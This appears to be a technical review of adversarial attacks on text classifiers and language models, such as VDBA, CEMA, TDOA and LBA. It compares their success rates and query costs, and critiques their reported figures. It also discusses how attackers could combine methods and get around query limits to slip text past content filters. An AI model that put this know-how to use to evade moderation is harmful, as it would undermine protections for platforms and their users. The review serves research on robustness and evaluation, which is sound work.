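The first 90 extra queries add about 25 points to the average, and the next 1,900 add 13. A service that limits each user to 100 queries would therefore do little to stop this attack. Even with a limit of 10, the attack would still succeed on two texts in five.

Each query also adds a training text, so the table does not isolate the value of the outputs. VDBA's results with ten victim texts and no queries help to separate the two effects. VDBA succeeded on 46.36% of SST5 texts against DistilBERT and 37.66% against RoBERTa. With ten queries, CEMA's success rate was eight points lower against DistilBERT and nearly 22 points higher against RoBERTa. Ten outputs therefore had no consistent effect, and with so few texts, the results may depend heavily on which ten the attacker draws.

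With 2,000 queries, the attacker has sent the model almost every SST5 victim text and every Emotion text, so the attack no longer uses few queries, although it still gets only one output per text.

### Querying with related texts

An attacker may prefer not to send the victim texts to the service before the attack, or may not have 100 of them. Wang and colleagues tested this situation by attacking SST5 sentences with 100 Emotion texts as the auxiliary texts, and the reverse.

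| Victim texts | Auxiliary texts | SST5 classifier, system A | Emotion classifier, system A | SST5 classifier, system B | Emotion classifier, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 | SST5 | 73.6% | 62.3% | 75.7% | 64.0% |
| SST5 | Emotion | 64.0% | 60.8% | 59.2% | 52.0% |
| Emotion | Emotion | 80.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotion | SST5 | 66.4% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 46.4% |

The average success rate falls from 67.7% to 54.2%. This is between the averages for 10 and 50 queries with the victim texts themselves, so by this measure, 100 related texts are less useful than 50 victim texts. The 66.45% success rate in the paper's summary of the test is the best of the eight results, and the worst is 36.0%.

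Wang and colleagues call this the "low-quality" setting, but both datasets consist of short English texts that express feelings. An attacker who guessed the wrong task would have worse auxiliary texts than these. The attacker would at least notice the mistake after querying the model, because the labels wouldn't fit the guess.

### How much of the gain comes from the outputs

The closest comparison between the two attacks is on SST5 texts and a DistilBERT classifier, where CEMA succeeded 73.57% of the time and VDBA 52.08%. Part of this 21-point gap comes from CEMA's larger changes to the texts, which left an average similarity of 0.934, against 0.950 for VDBA. When Wang and colleagues raised CEMA's threshold to 0.9 and used six attack methods instead of three, similarity rose to 0.95 and success fell to 67.16%, about 15 points above VDBA at equal similarity.

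The set of attack methods matters at least as much as the queries. With only TextBugger, CEMA's success on the same texts and classifier fell from 73.6% to 50.4%, and its average over all eight combinations fell from 67.7% to 37.3%. That 30-point drop is larger than the drop from cutting the budget from 100 queries to 10. VDBA's main experiments used five methods and CEMA's used three, but three good methods could outperform five worse ones.

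The voting rule also differs, but it probably does not explain most of the gap. With one attack method, CEMA has only one candidate per text, so no vote takes place. It still succeeded 50.4% of the time against DistilBERT and 43.8% against RoBERTa, compared with 31.27% and 23.71% for VDBA with one method. This advantage of about 20 points may come from the outputs, the choice of method, CEMA's looser similarity threshold, or VDBA's requirement of a minimum drop.

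Another test is hard to interpret. Replacing the embeddings with one-hot vectors left CEMA's average success at about 67.7%. These vectors still record which label each text received, so the labels may account for this success, but the result is also consistent with the clusters hardly mattering.

The queries brought no visible gain against language models. VDBA's best result was 45.99% and CEMA's was 38.63%, although CEMA's prompt also asked for translations and the two attacks were tested on partly different sets of models.

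Running CEMA twice on the same 100 texts, once with the output embeddings and once without, would settle much of this. If the attacks, threshold and voting rule stayed the same, the difference in attack success would show how much the 100 outputs help.

### Whether attack methods succeed independently

CEMA justifies using several attack methods partly with a theorem that, like VDBA's, assumes independent attempts. In the CEMA paper, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on five methods. For each pair, they multiplied the two success rates to get the share of texts on which both methods would succeed if they were independent, then subtracted the share on which both did succeed. The difference averaged 0.17 percentage points over the ten pairs, and they concluded that the methods are close to independent.

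That average hides larger differences because positive and negative ones cancel, as four of the ten pairs show. In the table, PSO is an older attack that uses the model's probabilities to search for word substitutions, while HotFlip and FD use gradients.

| Methods | Both succeed, if independent | Both succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug and PSO | 40.16% | 35.00% | +5.16 |
| FD and PSO | 30.98% | 30.50% | +0.48 |
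| HotFlip and PSO | 55.46% | 58.00% | −2.54 |
| TextBugger and HotFlip | 52.56% | 57.50% | −4.94 |

Ignoring the signs, the average difference is 2.4 points. Some of that is sampling error. All the observed rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 texts. If two methods with success rates p and q are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) / n)

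For TextBugger and HotFlip, which each succeeded on 72.5% of texts, this comes to 1.4 points. Their difference of 4.94 points is 3.5 times as large, and DeepWordBug and PSO differ by a similar multiple in the opposite direction. Chance alone would rarely produce either result. TextBugger and HotFlip tend to succeed on the same texts, and DeepWordBug and PSO on different ones.

This affects how much a second method adds. If TextBugger and HotFlip failed independently, both would fail on 7.6% of texts, but in the test both failed on 12.5%. One step in the paper's proof is the claim that when methods are dependent, the chance that all of them fail is at most the product of their separate chances of failing. The result contradicts this claim, but the theorem's conclusion still holds, because adding a candidate to a pool can't make the pool less likely to contain a working one.

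Strong attacks may succeed on even more of the same texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) tried existing hard-label attacks on each text in turn, stopping at the first acceptable success. On the 100 texts used to choose the sequence, the three best attacks mostly succeeded on the same ones. Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task, a sequence of these three later changed the label of 49.5% of Yahoo questions, while a sequence that replaced two of them with weaker attacks changed 56.5%.

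If the attacks were independent and had enough queries, the three strongest would normally do better together. But the sequence reached 49.5%, while HQA-attack, which runs first in it, reached 55.8% alone with the same budget. Adding two more attacks after it should not have lowered the rate, so although the attacks plausibly overlap, this comparison is weak evidence of how much.

### Spending the queries on each text

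Hard-label attacks usually adjust a text, check the victim model's label and adjust the text again, so what they learn about one text helps little with the next. Three papers from 2026 try to make this process more efficient.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts, like HQA-attack, from a randomly altered text that the model already misclassifies, and uses the remaining queries to bring it closer to the original. It repeatedly picks one of the changed words and tries another synonym. It scores each new version for similarity, fluency and how often changes to that word have flipped the label in earlier attempts, and usually rejects low-scoring versions without querying the model.

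*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text and masks random words to find a small group that keeps the label the same as long as the group is left unmasked. In "We had a lovely evening and the waiter was charming", the label might stay positive in nearly every version that keeps "lovely" and "charming". PivotAttack then replaces those words with synonyms. Finding the group can take up to 80% of the query budget.

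The table gives results at the smallest budgets for which the papers report exact rates. SST-2, like MR, contains short film reviews.

| Attack | Victim model and dataset | Maximum queries per text | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | BERT, MR | 50 | 90.66% | 14.0% |
| LBA | BERT, AG | 100 | 77.97% | 14.3% |
| LBA | BERT, Yelp | 200 | 97.13% | 8.2% |
| LBA | BERT, IMDB | 400 | 87.31% | 4.2% |
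| PivotAttack | BERT, MR | 100 | 47.5% | 5.9% |
| PivotAttack | BERT, Yelp | 100 | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| OASIS | DistilBERT, SST-2 | 1,000 | 44.8% | 6.9% |
| OASIS | DistilBERT, Yelp | 1,000 | 75.1% | 4.0% |

The success rates of these attacks are not directly comparable because the attacks limit changes to the text differently. This matters because LBA appears to do far better with 50 queries than PivotAttack does with 100. OASIS allows changes to at most 10% of the words and requires a similarity of 0.9. PivotAttack starts from a 10% limit and relaxes it while queries remain. LBA tries to keep changes small but has no stated limit.

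Both teams ran an older attack, Leap, against BERT on the MR dataset, and their results show how much the limit on changed words matters. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 90.66% with 50 queries and 23.6% of the words changed. Liang and colleagues report 37.6% with 100 queries and 5.0% of the words changed. The BERT models may have differed somewhat, but doubling the queries did not make up for the stricter limit.

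Guo and colleagues started all five hard-label attacks in their test from the same random replacements, so the 90.66% success rate comes from that shared start and is the same for all five. LBA improves on the other four by keeping its texts closer to the originals. On MR, it changed 14.0% of the words and reached a similarity of 0.848, while the others changed 21.6% to 31.0% and reached 0.720 to 0.794.

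Even so, many of the altered sentences may have changed in meaning. GPT-4o assigned the correct label to 91.5% of the original MR sentences but to only 66.2% of LBA's versions. If LBA's successes count only when GPT-4o still gives the correct label, its success rate falls from 90.7% to about 60% (0.907 × 0.662). This estimate may be too low, since an altered sentence that fools BERT can also fool GPT-4o even if its meaning hasn't changed.

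With very few queries, attacks that use probabilities can do worse than attacks that use only labels. On MR with 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded 13.69% of the time and TextBugger 32.57%, because they use many of their queries to find the important words, while the random start uses its queries to change the label. With 150 queries, TextFooler caught up considerably, reaching 73.24%, but its edits were also larger.

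More queries can help a great deal when edits are limited. Against DistilBERT on Yelp reviews, Leap succeeded 7.6% of the time with 100 queries in the PivotAttack tests and 52.0% of the time with 1,000 queries in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Extra queries help most on long reviews, because the attacker has to find the few words that matter among many more candidates.

### Queries per text and queries in total

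CEMA makes 100 queries in total, regardless of how many texts it then attacks, while PivotAttack can make 100 queries for each text. The following counts are for an attacker with 2,000 texts.

| Attack | Preparation | Queries for each text | Total for 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDBA | 0 | 1, to submit the result | 2,000 |
| CEMA | 100 | 1, to submit the result | 2,100 |
| LBA, short reviews | 0 | 50 | 100,000 |
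| PivotAttack | 0 | Up to 100 | Up to 200,000 |
| LBA, long reviews | 0 | 400 | 800,000 |
| OASIS | 0 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000,000 |

The totals reported in the VDBA and CEMA papers, 0 and 100 queries respectively, exclude submitting the final texts to the victim model. The other attacks test their final texts within their query budgets. Under a limit of 50 messages a day, like the one on o1-mini, CEMA would need two days for preparation and another 40 to submit its 2,000 results. LBA would need 2,000 days at its smallest budget.

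To change a single text, LBA would need only 50 queries, while CEMA would need 101 queries and 99 other texts to learn from. With three or more texts to change, CEMA uses fewer queries, since 100 + 3 is less than 3 × 50.

The extra queries let an attacker who uses LBA or PivotAttack confirm that a text works before relying on it, whereas an attacker who uses CEMA finds out only on submission. This matters much more to someone with one message that has to get through than to someone posting thousands of interchangeable messages.

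An attacker could also run CEMA first and use LBA only on the texts where it fails. At CEMA's success rate of 73.57%, about 529 of the 2,000 texts would remain, and 50 queries on each would bring the total to 28,550, less than a third of what LBA needs alone. The remaining texts would probably be harder than average, so LBA might succeed less often on them than it usually does.

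## When the set of output labels is unknown or varies

An ordinary attack tries to change one label, but a multi-label classifier can return several labels for the same text, and a language model used as a classifier can answer with a label that is not on its list. Wang and colleagues describe an attack for both cases, the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA), in a September 2025 preprint. TDOA queries the victim model with 50 texts, sorts them and their labels into three broad groups, and attacks the groups instead of the labels. With one attempt per text, it removed up to 52.87% of the labels returned by multi-label models and changed 32% to 51% of the answers of two GPT models.

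### Why an ordinary attack stops too early

A multi-label classifier typically gives each label its own probability and returns every label above a cut-off, such as 0.5. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a model returns joy, love and surprise for "We had a lovely evening and the waiter was charming", with these made-up probabilities:

| Label | Original sentence | After one replacement |
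|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Love | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 0.55 | 0.54 |

An ordinary attack changes words until a different label becomes the most probable. Here, replacing one word makes "love" more probable than "joy", so the attack stops, although the model still returns all three labels.

An attacker who can see the probabilities can fix this by changing the goal. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for attacks on text, keeps an attack's goal separate from its search for word changes, so a researcher can replace the goal and keep the rest. Qaraei and Babbar (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, give a suitable score. They hide each word in turn and add up the fall in the model's scores g over all the labels it had predicted:

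score(wᵢ) = Σ [g_l(full text) − g_l(text without wᵢ)], summed over the predicted labels l

Qaraei and Babbar tested models that chose from about 13,000 labels for products and 31,000 for Wikipedia articles. They targeted one label at a time and found it much easier to remove a correct label than to add a wrong one. Rare labels were the easiest to remove. Replacing the single word "executives" with "companies" in an article on shorthand pushed the label "shorthand" out of the top five, though it only dropped from fifth place to seventh.

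An attacker who sees only the returned labels can't calculate this score. A set of labels gives slightly more feedback than a single label, because labels can disappear from it one at a time, but deleting one word often removes none of them.

### Language models that answer outside the list

A language model told to choose among sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise might output "happy", which is not on the list. How often this happens depends on the model and the task. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained for the task produced new labels for only 100 of 39,172 examples (0.26%), and most were near misses such as "shipping-issue". *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (2023) reports a rate of 1% to 2% for models without task-specific training. In *Text Classification in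 the LLM Era* (2025), models sometimes added an explanation to the label despite software meant to prevent it. Some open models did so in up to 10% of answers.

Answers outside the list are therefore usually a minor obstacle for an attacker, and the lack of probabilities matters more. The attack by Sultana and colleagues works without probabilities by having a language model propose the changes, which takes up to eight rounds of queries per text. TDOA instead gets probabilities from a substitute model.

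Answers outside the label list can still inflate a success rate. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the answer to the altered text differs from the answer to the original, so a change from "joy" to "happy" would qualify. Each text has two answers, so if 2% of answers are outside the list, at most 4% of texts could be affected, and if 10% are, up to 20% could be. Other researchers have counted such answers as errors or replaced them with the most common label. Someone testing a working system should handle them as the system does, because a change from "joy" to "happy" is harmless if the system treats both as the same label.

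### How TDOA works

The attack has seven steps:

1. Send 50 of the victim texts to the victim model and record the labels it returns.
2. Convert each text into one embedding and its labels into another, and join the two.
3. Sort the joined embeddings into three clusters with K-means.
4. Train a substitute model to predict the cluster from the text alone.
5. For each victim text, find the cluster whose texts are, on average, furthest from it in meaning.
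6. Rank the words by how much deleting each one raises the substitute's probability for that cluster.
7. Replace the words in that order, each time with the synonym that raises this probability most, until the substitute predicts a different cluster or the similarity falls to 0.94.

The first four steps resemble CEMA's. Each text ends up in exactly one cluster, however many labels it has. The attacker doesn't need the full list of labels, which 50 texts may not include. A label that the model gives to 1% of texts has a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample.

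As in VDBA, the clusters serve as coarse labels, and the attack assumes that a text moved to another cluster will also lose its finer labels. This assumption may fail when a text has mixed labels. In an example from the TDOA paper, a text labeled with disappointment, annoyance, remorse and surprise falls into a negative cluster. Moving it out of that cluster may remove the first three labels but leave surprise, which can also be pleasant.

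Aiming for the farthest cluster is meant to make such failures less common. The score for each word is

score(wᵢ) = P(farthest cluster | sentence without wᵢ) − P(farthest cluster | full sentence)

Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Mike hate this awful food". The substitute gives the farthest cluster a probability of 0.06 for this sentence, and deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability most. The other numbers in this table are invented.

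| Deleted word | Farthest cluster | Middle cluster | Original cluster | Rise in farthest | Fall in original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Mike | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| this | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| awful | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| food | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

TDOA first replaces "hate" with "abhor" and then moves on to "awful". An attack that used only the original cluster would start with "food", but deleting that word mostly moves the sentence into the middle cluster.

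TDOA's stopping rule partly defeats the purpose of aiming for the farthest cluster. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary attack on a text near a boundary may stop as soon as the text crosses it, before the victim model's labels have changed. TDOA uses the farthest cluster to choose which words to change, but by their formula it also stops when the substitute predicts any other cluster, including the middle one.

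The published training settings also look insufficient, as they did for VDBA's smallest samples. Three passes through fifty texts give only six small updates to the substitute's weights. A new classifier with three outputs starts with each at roughly one third, and six small updates seem too few to lower one of them to 0.06.

### Counting the labels that disappear

With several labels, an attack can succeed partially. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the average share of the original labels that the attack removes, which they call LI-ASR:

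LI-ASR = 1 − (1/n) Σ |yᵢ ∩ ỹᵢ| / |yᵢ|

Here n is the number of texts, yᵢ is the set of labels for an original text, and ỹᵢ is the set for its altered version. If {joy, love, surprise} becomes {joy}, one of the three labels remains, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The table compares this measure with two others that are stricter or looser, using the same original labels.

| Labels after the attack | Share removed | At least one removed | All removed |
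|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, love, surprise, anger | 0 | No | No |
| Joy, love | 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Joy | 2/3 | Yes | No |
| Anger | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Added labels don't count, as the first row shows. Qaraei and Babbar define an untargeted attack as successful if it removes at least one correct label, so they would count the other three rows as complete successes.

TDOA's best score of 52.87% therefore means that at most 52.87% of texts lost all their labels, and at least 52.87% lost one or more. Losing one label may not get a text past a filter. If a website blocks every comment labelled "insult" or "threat", it still blocks a comment that had both labels and lost one, even though the attack scores one half on that comment.

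Some attackers want to remove one label and keep the rest. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) defines a targeted attack as one that changes one set of labels and holds another fixed. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) studied models outside text classification and found that attacking some labels often changes others. Forcing the others to stay the same made the attack less effective. TDOA doesn't try to keep any label, so its results probably overstate what an attacker who wants to keep the other labels could achieve.

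### Results with one attempt per text

Wang and colleagues attacked three multi-label models trained on Go-Emotions. The table gives the share of labels removed, with the best older attack of each kind for comparison.

| Victim texts | Victim model | TDOA, one attempt | Best older attack using labels only | Best older attack using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | BERT | 42.32% | 24.88% | 34.08% |
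| Emotion | DistilBERT | 52.87% | 24.91% | 39.04% |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | 41.55% | 28.16% | 33.65% |
| SST5 | BERT | 32.11% | 19.82% | 28.34% |
| SST5 | DistilBERT | 46.09% | 24.45% | 37.56% |
| SST5 | RoBERTa | 29.34% | 22.24% | 28.36% |

TDOA leads in every row, but in the last row it beats the best attack that uses probabilities by only one point. The older attacks made about 9 to 30 queries per text, which is few for attacks of this type.

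Tests on ordinary single-label classifiers suggest that the older attacks perform poorly when a text has several labels. On SST5 sentences, TextBugger changed the label of a single-label DistilBERT model 79.1% of the time and of a RoBERTa model 69.1% of the time. Against the multi-label versions, it removed only 28.25% and 21.52% of labels. TDOA's figures fell much less, from 50.6% and 42.5% to 46.09% and 29.34%. The comparison is imperfect because the models had different training data and TextBugger made more queries against the single-label ones. But one would expect a large drop from an attack that stops once the top label changes.

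Against the single-label models, TDOA did about as well as VDBA, which reached 52.08% and 45.03% at nearly the same similarity. VDBA had all 2,210 sentences but no labels, while TDOA had the victim model's labels for 50. For this task, a few dozen labels seem to help about as much as two thousand unlabelled texts.

The language models in the tests were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced.

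| Victim texts | Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | TDOA, one attempt | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Emotion | TDOA, five attempts | 63.7% | 75.2% |
| Emotion | CE Attack | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| SST5 | TDOA, one attempt | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| SST5 | TDOA, five attempts | 56.1% | 80.7% |
| SST5 | CE Attack | 55.6% | 66.8% |

CE Attack prompts the language model to rate its confidence in its answer, which partly makes up for the missing probabilities. With 12 to 17 queries per text, it beat a single attempt by TDOA in all four cases. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that TDOA outperformed the methods limited to fewer than 30 queries per text. Every attack in the comparison averaged fewer than 30. TDOA changed the texts less, with a similarity of about 0.97 against 0.93 or 0.94.

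GPT-4.1 was easier to attack than the older GPT-4o, by 9.5 points on Emotion and 18.8 on SST5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a newer model is not always safer.

The preprint is visibly unfinished. Its introduction gives one success rate as "XX". The experimental setup lists attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 and tests on two more classification datasets, but the preprint reports no results for them. The average for five attempts on SST5 is 69.37% in the text but 68.4% in the table. There seems to be no corrected version.

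### What five attempts add

In the five-attempt version, the attacker sends up to five altered versions of a text and succeeds if any one of them works. On Emotion, the average for the two language models rises from about 45.5% to 69.4%. If the attempts were independent, it would rise to

1 − (1 − 0.455)⁵ ≈ 95%

so the attempts are far from independent, or the later versions are much worse than the first. Both explanations can reproduce the result.

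Suppose 30% of texts resist every attempt, and each attempt on the others succeeds 65% of the time. One attempt then works on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of texts, and at least one of five works on 69.6%. Alternatively, suppose the attempts are independent, but the first succeeds 45.5% of the time and each of the other four just 13.4%. At least one of the five then works on 69.3% of texts.

After ten attempts, the attacker's success rate would be 70% under the first explanation and 85% under the second. If the first is right, a service gains almost nothing by blocking users after five failures, because nearly every text that could get through will have done so by then. The first explanation seems more likely, since all the versions come from the same substitute, but a tester can check by measuring how often each of the five versions works on its own. If the fifth version succeeds nearly as often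 as the first, the low total must come from texts on which all five fail.

A tester would first have to decide how to produce the five versions, because the published procedure describes how to make only one. The paper's highest success rate, 82.68% against the single-label DistilBERT model, also depends on having all five, since the rate with one attempt was 50.6%.

Extra attempts require many more queries when the attacker has many texts. An attacker with 2,000 texts needs 2,050 queries to try each one once, including 50 for preparation, and up to 10,050 to try each one five times.

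### Treating translations as labels

Wang and colleagues also applied TDOA to translation by treating every possible translation as a label, so the set of labels is unlimited. They attacked the translation services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu. One attempt lowered the BLEU score by between 23% and 57%, and five attempts by between 27% and 64%.

The largest margin over earlier attacks in the results is 0.11. The abstract gives the margin as 0.64, but that is the size of TDOA's own effect. For English to Chinese on Baidu, an earlier attack, PROTES, caused a larger fall than TDOA (68% against 60%), though its altered sentences were much less similar to the originals (0.669 against 0.870). BLEU exaggerates the damage here, as it did for CEMA.

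### Whether clusters beat the victim model's own training data

One experiment replaced TDOA's substitute with other multi-label models trained on Go-Emotions, the victim models' own dataset. The share of labels removed fell by 26.15 percentage points on average, from about 41% to 15%. This is surprising because the replacement models' decision boundaries should have been much closer to the victims' than those of a substitute trained on 50 texts.

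The most likely reason is that the replacement models gave the attack a worse goal. With 28 labels, a small edit can change the top label from joy to love, which stops the attack even though the victim model still returns most of the original labels. With three broad clusters, the attack has to continue until the overall sentiment changes.

The similarity scores fit this explanation. Using clusters lowered them by about 0.01, which Wang and colleagues consider a small loss. But the average similarity with clusters was about 0.97, so the clustered attack moved texts roughly 50% farther from the originals, a distance of 0.03 instead of 0.02.

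A fairer test would group the Go-Emotions models' 28 labels into positive, neutral and negative, and continue each attack until the text's predicted label fell in a different group. If the gap disappeared, the clusters would have given the attack a better goal but no better knowledge of the victim model. An attacker who had the training data could then use that data to pursue the broader goal.

For the language models, the experiment used Claude as the replacement, and success fell by 22.95 points. But TDOA ranks words by the substitute's probabilities, which Claude doesn't provide, so the drop may reflect the loss of probabilities more than the loss of clusters.

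Other experiments suggest that the exact clusters don't matter much. Replacing the embeddings with one-hot vectors made no consistent difference. On Emotion, the share of labels removed ranged from 41.36% to 53.65% across three clustering algorithms, and Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to chance. If chance can explain a 12-point spread, it could also explain TDOA's lead over attacks with probabilities in five of the six rows above.

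### Why more clusters help TDOA

| Clusters | Labels removed, multi-label models | Answers changed, GPT models | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.84% | 38.03% | 0.976 |
| 3 | 40.71% | 43.47% | 0.970 |
| 4 | 46.56% | 50.40% | 0.947 |

Extra clusters had the opposite effect on VDBA and CEMA. Raising the number of clusters from two to four lowered CEMA's average success by about 12.5 points on each dataset.

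For those attacks, a move to any other cluster is enough. Suppose again that sentiment runs from 0 to 1, and a very negative review sits at 0.1. With two equal clusters, the attack must push the review past 0.5, which will usually change the victim model's label. With four, it only has to push the review past 0.25, where the review may still count as very negative or close to it. TDOA instead aims at the furthest cluster, whose centre is at 0.75 with two clusters and 0.875 with four, so adding clusters moves the target further from the text.

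This is essentially Wang and colleagues' explanation, but TDOA's stopping rule complicates it, because the review should also stop at 0.25 on its way to the far end. With four clusters, the average similarity was 0.947, just above the threshold of 0.94, so the attack probably often continued past 0.25 until it reached the threshold. Words that raise the probability of a distant cluster may do little to lower that of the original one, and the attack would then need more replacements to change the substitute's prediction.

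Larger edits account for some of the gain. Going from three clusters to four moved the altered texts 77% further from the originals, and targeting the farthest cluster also moved them further. Without that targeting, similarity to the originals rose from 0.969 to 0.978, but the share of labels removed fell from 40.71% to 33.81%.

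## Judging whether a reported success rate is real

Two attacks that each succeed 45% of the time may pose very different threats. The rate depends on which texts the researchers counted, how many labels the classifier has and how heavily the attack edited the texts. Some predicted labels would have changed after almost any edit, and others changed because the edit changed the text's meaning. Papers usually contain enough numbers to check some of these factors.

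### Which texts count

In the VDBA paper, Wang and colleagues divide the number of successes by all altered texts. In the Q-FAKER paper, Na and colleagues count only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The choice makes little difference when the classifier is accurate. Q-FAKER's victim model for FAS, one of the sensitive-information datasets, labelled 97.4% of the original texts correctly, so a success rate of 43.3% on those texts corresponds to about 42% of all the texts.

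A classifier with five sentiment labels is likely to make many more mistakes. Suppose one labels 55 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack has these results:

| Original prediction | Label changed | Label unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 33 | 55 |
| Wrong | 23 | 22 | 45 |

Counting every changed label among the 100 reviews gives a success rate of 45%. Counting only the reviews that the model classified correctly gives 22 out of 55, or 40%. The other 23 changes were to misclassified reviews, which are easier to change here because such texts often lie near a decision boundary. Suppose 8 of those 23 changes produced the correct label. They still count towards the 45%, although the attack corrected the classifier's errors on those reviews. Accuracy falls from 55% to 41%, a drop of 14 percentage points, which is much smaller than a reader would expect from a 45% success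 rate.

The CEMA paper leaves unclear whether its success rate excludes texts that the model misclassified before the attack. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues require that the model labelled the original text correctly, but they define the correct label as the model's own prediction, so every text meets this requirement.

Readers can sometimes work out from the percentages which texts were counted. The Emotion test set has 2,000 messages, so a rate that covers all of them must be a multiple of 0.05%. Every Emotion rate in VDBA's results fits, from 27.35% with five texts to 61.60% with four rounds of clustering. If the researchers had counted only correctly classified messages, and there were 1,853 of them, for example, about four in five of the rates would have ended in a digit other than 0 or 5. CEMA's Emotion rates fit as well, so both attacks almost certainly count every changed label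 as a success. The check is less conclusive on SST5, which has 2,210 sentences. VDBA's 45.03% doesn't match a whole number of them, since 995 would give 45.02% and 996 would give 45.07%.

An average query count also depends on whether it includes failed attacks. Na and colleagues say they averaged their results over successful attacks, but their query count for CT-GAT must include failures. CT-GAT succeeded on 0.2% of Enron emails, or two in a sample of 1,000, with a reported average of 9.99 queries. Two whole numbers can't average 9.99. But if each failure counts as ten queries, the maximum allowed, and the two successes took an average of five, the overall average is 9.99. The figures for some of the other attacks seem to leave failures out. SememePSO, for example, succeeded on 0.1% of the Assassin emails with an average of 5.00 queries. The query counts in that comparison therefore make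 CT-GAT look less efficient than it was.

### Edits that would change the label anyway

Any edit changes some labels. CEMA's tests on language models include a baseline for this, in which Wang and colleagues removed the last letter from a random 40% of the words. If random edits change a share r of the labels and the attack changes a share a, a rough correction is

corrected rate = (a − r) / (1 − r)

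For GPT-4o on SST5, random deletion changed 15.33% of the labels and CEMA changed 38.63%. Out of 1,000 sentences, random deletion would flip about 153 labels and CEMA about 386. The difference of 233 is 27.5% of the 847 labels that random deletion would leave unchanged.

| Model and texts | Random deletion | CEMA | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 14.20% | 32.05% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 15.33% | 38.63% | 27.5% |
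| Claude 3.5, Emotion | 17.65% | 36.80% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5, SST5 | 16.27% | 37.12% | 24.9% |

The correction assumes that CEMA also flips every text that chance flips. If CEMA misses some of the 153, it must flip more of the other 847, so 27.5% is the lowest value consistent with the two rates.

It also assumes that random deletion changes a text about as much as CEMA does, which could be wrong in either direction. Wang and colleagues give no similarity scores for the randomly edited texts. The corrected rate would be 18% if random edits as heavy as CEMA's flipped 25% of the labels, and 32% if they flipped only 10%.

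A language model may also give two different answers to the same unedited text. Sending every original text twice would show how often this happens, but the CEMA paper reports no such test. Some of the 15.33% may therefore come from this variation and not from the missing letters.

Random deletion accounts for even more of the damage to some translations. On Emotion texts, it lowered GPT-4o's BLEU score for French to 0.47, and CEMA lowered it to 0.39. If an unedited text scores 1, random deletion did 87% as much damage as CEMA. For Chinese, random deletion lowered the score to 0.64 and CEMA lowered it to 0.33, so random deletion did 54% as much damage.

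The VDBA and TDOA papers report no random baseline for the ordinary classifiers. The best substitute is VDBA's 19.37% success rate against a model that sorts questions, a task unrelated to the attack. Emoji Attack, a competitor of TDOA that uses sequences of emoji, also suggests how easily answers change. With nine or ten queries per text, it changed between 45% and 50% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some of the new answers may have been right, since an emoji can express an emotion.

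### Why more labels make success easier

When a classifier's labels are closely related, an attack can succeed by changing the prediction only slightly. On a five-label scale, moving a review from "very negative" to "negative" counts as a full success, although two careful readers might disagree about which label the original review deserved.

In a hypothetical example, sentiment runs from 0 to 1, texts are spread evenly along this scale, and each of k labels covers an equal share of it. An edit raises every text's score by 0.1, capped at 1. At each of the k − 1 boundaries between labels, the tenth of all texts that lie just below it cross into the next label. The edit therefore changes the label of a share of texts equal to 0.1 × (k − 1), as long as each label is at least 0.1 wide.

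| Number of labels | Share of texts whose label changes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 28 | 96% |

With 28 labels, each label covers a smaller range of meaning than the edit changes, so a text keeps its label only if it already had the top label. The edits are the same in every row.

VDBA's success rate on SST5 sentences jumps similarly, from 45.03% against a RoBERTa model with five labels to 85.68% against one with 28. Both models presumably received the same altered sentences, so better alterations can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that when the task matches, more labels mean smaller distances between them and a higher success rate.

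TDOA's results suggest that much of the 85.68% success rate comes from shifts between neighbouring emotions. Against a RoBERTa model that could return several of the same 28 labels at once, TDOA removed only 29.34% of the labels from SST5 sentences. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks and models differ and TDOA changed the texts slightly less. But a multi-label model can keep returning two emotions when an edit only swaps their order.

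The number of labels matters less when it varies only slightly between tasks. In VDBA's main tests, where the victim texts matched the training data, the success rates were 41.51% and 46.33% with four news topics, 45.03% and 52.08% with five levels of sentiment, and between 42% and 44% with six emotions or six types of question. These tasks differ in too many other ways for us to detect a small effect from the number of labels.

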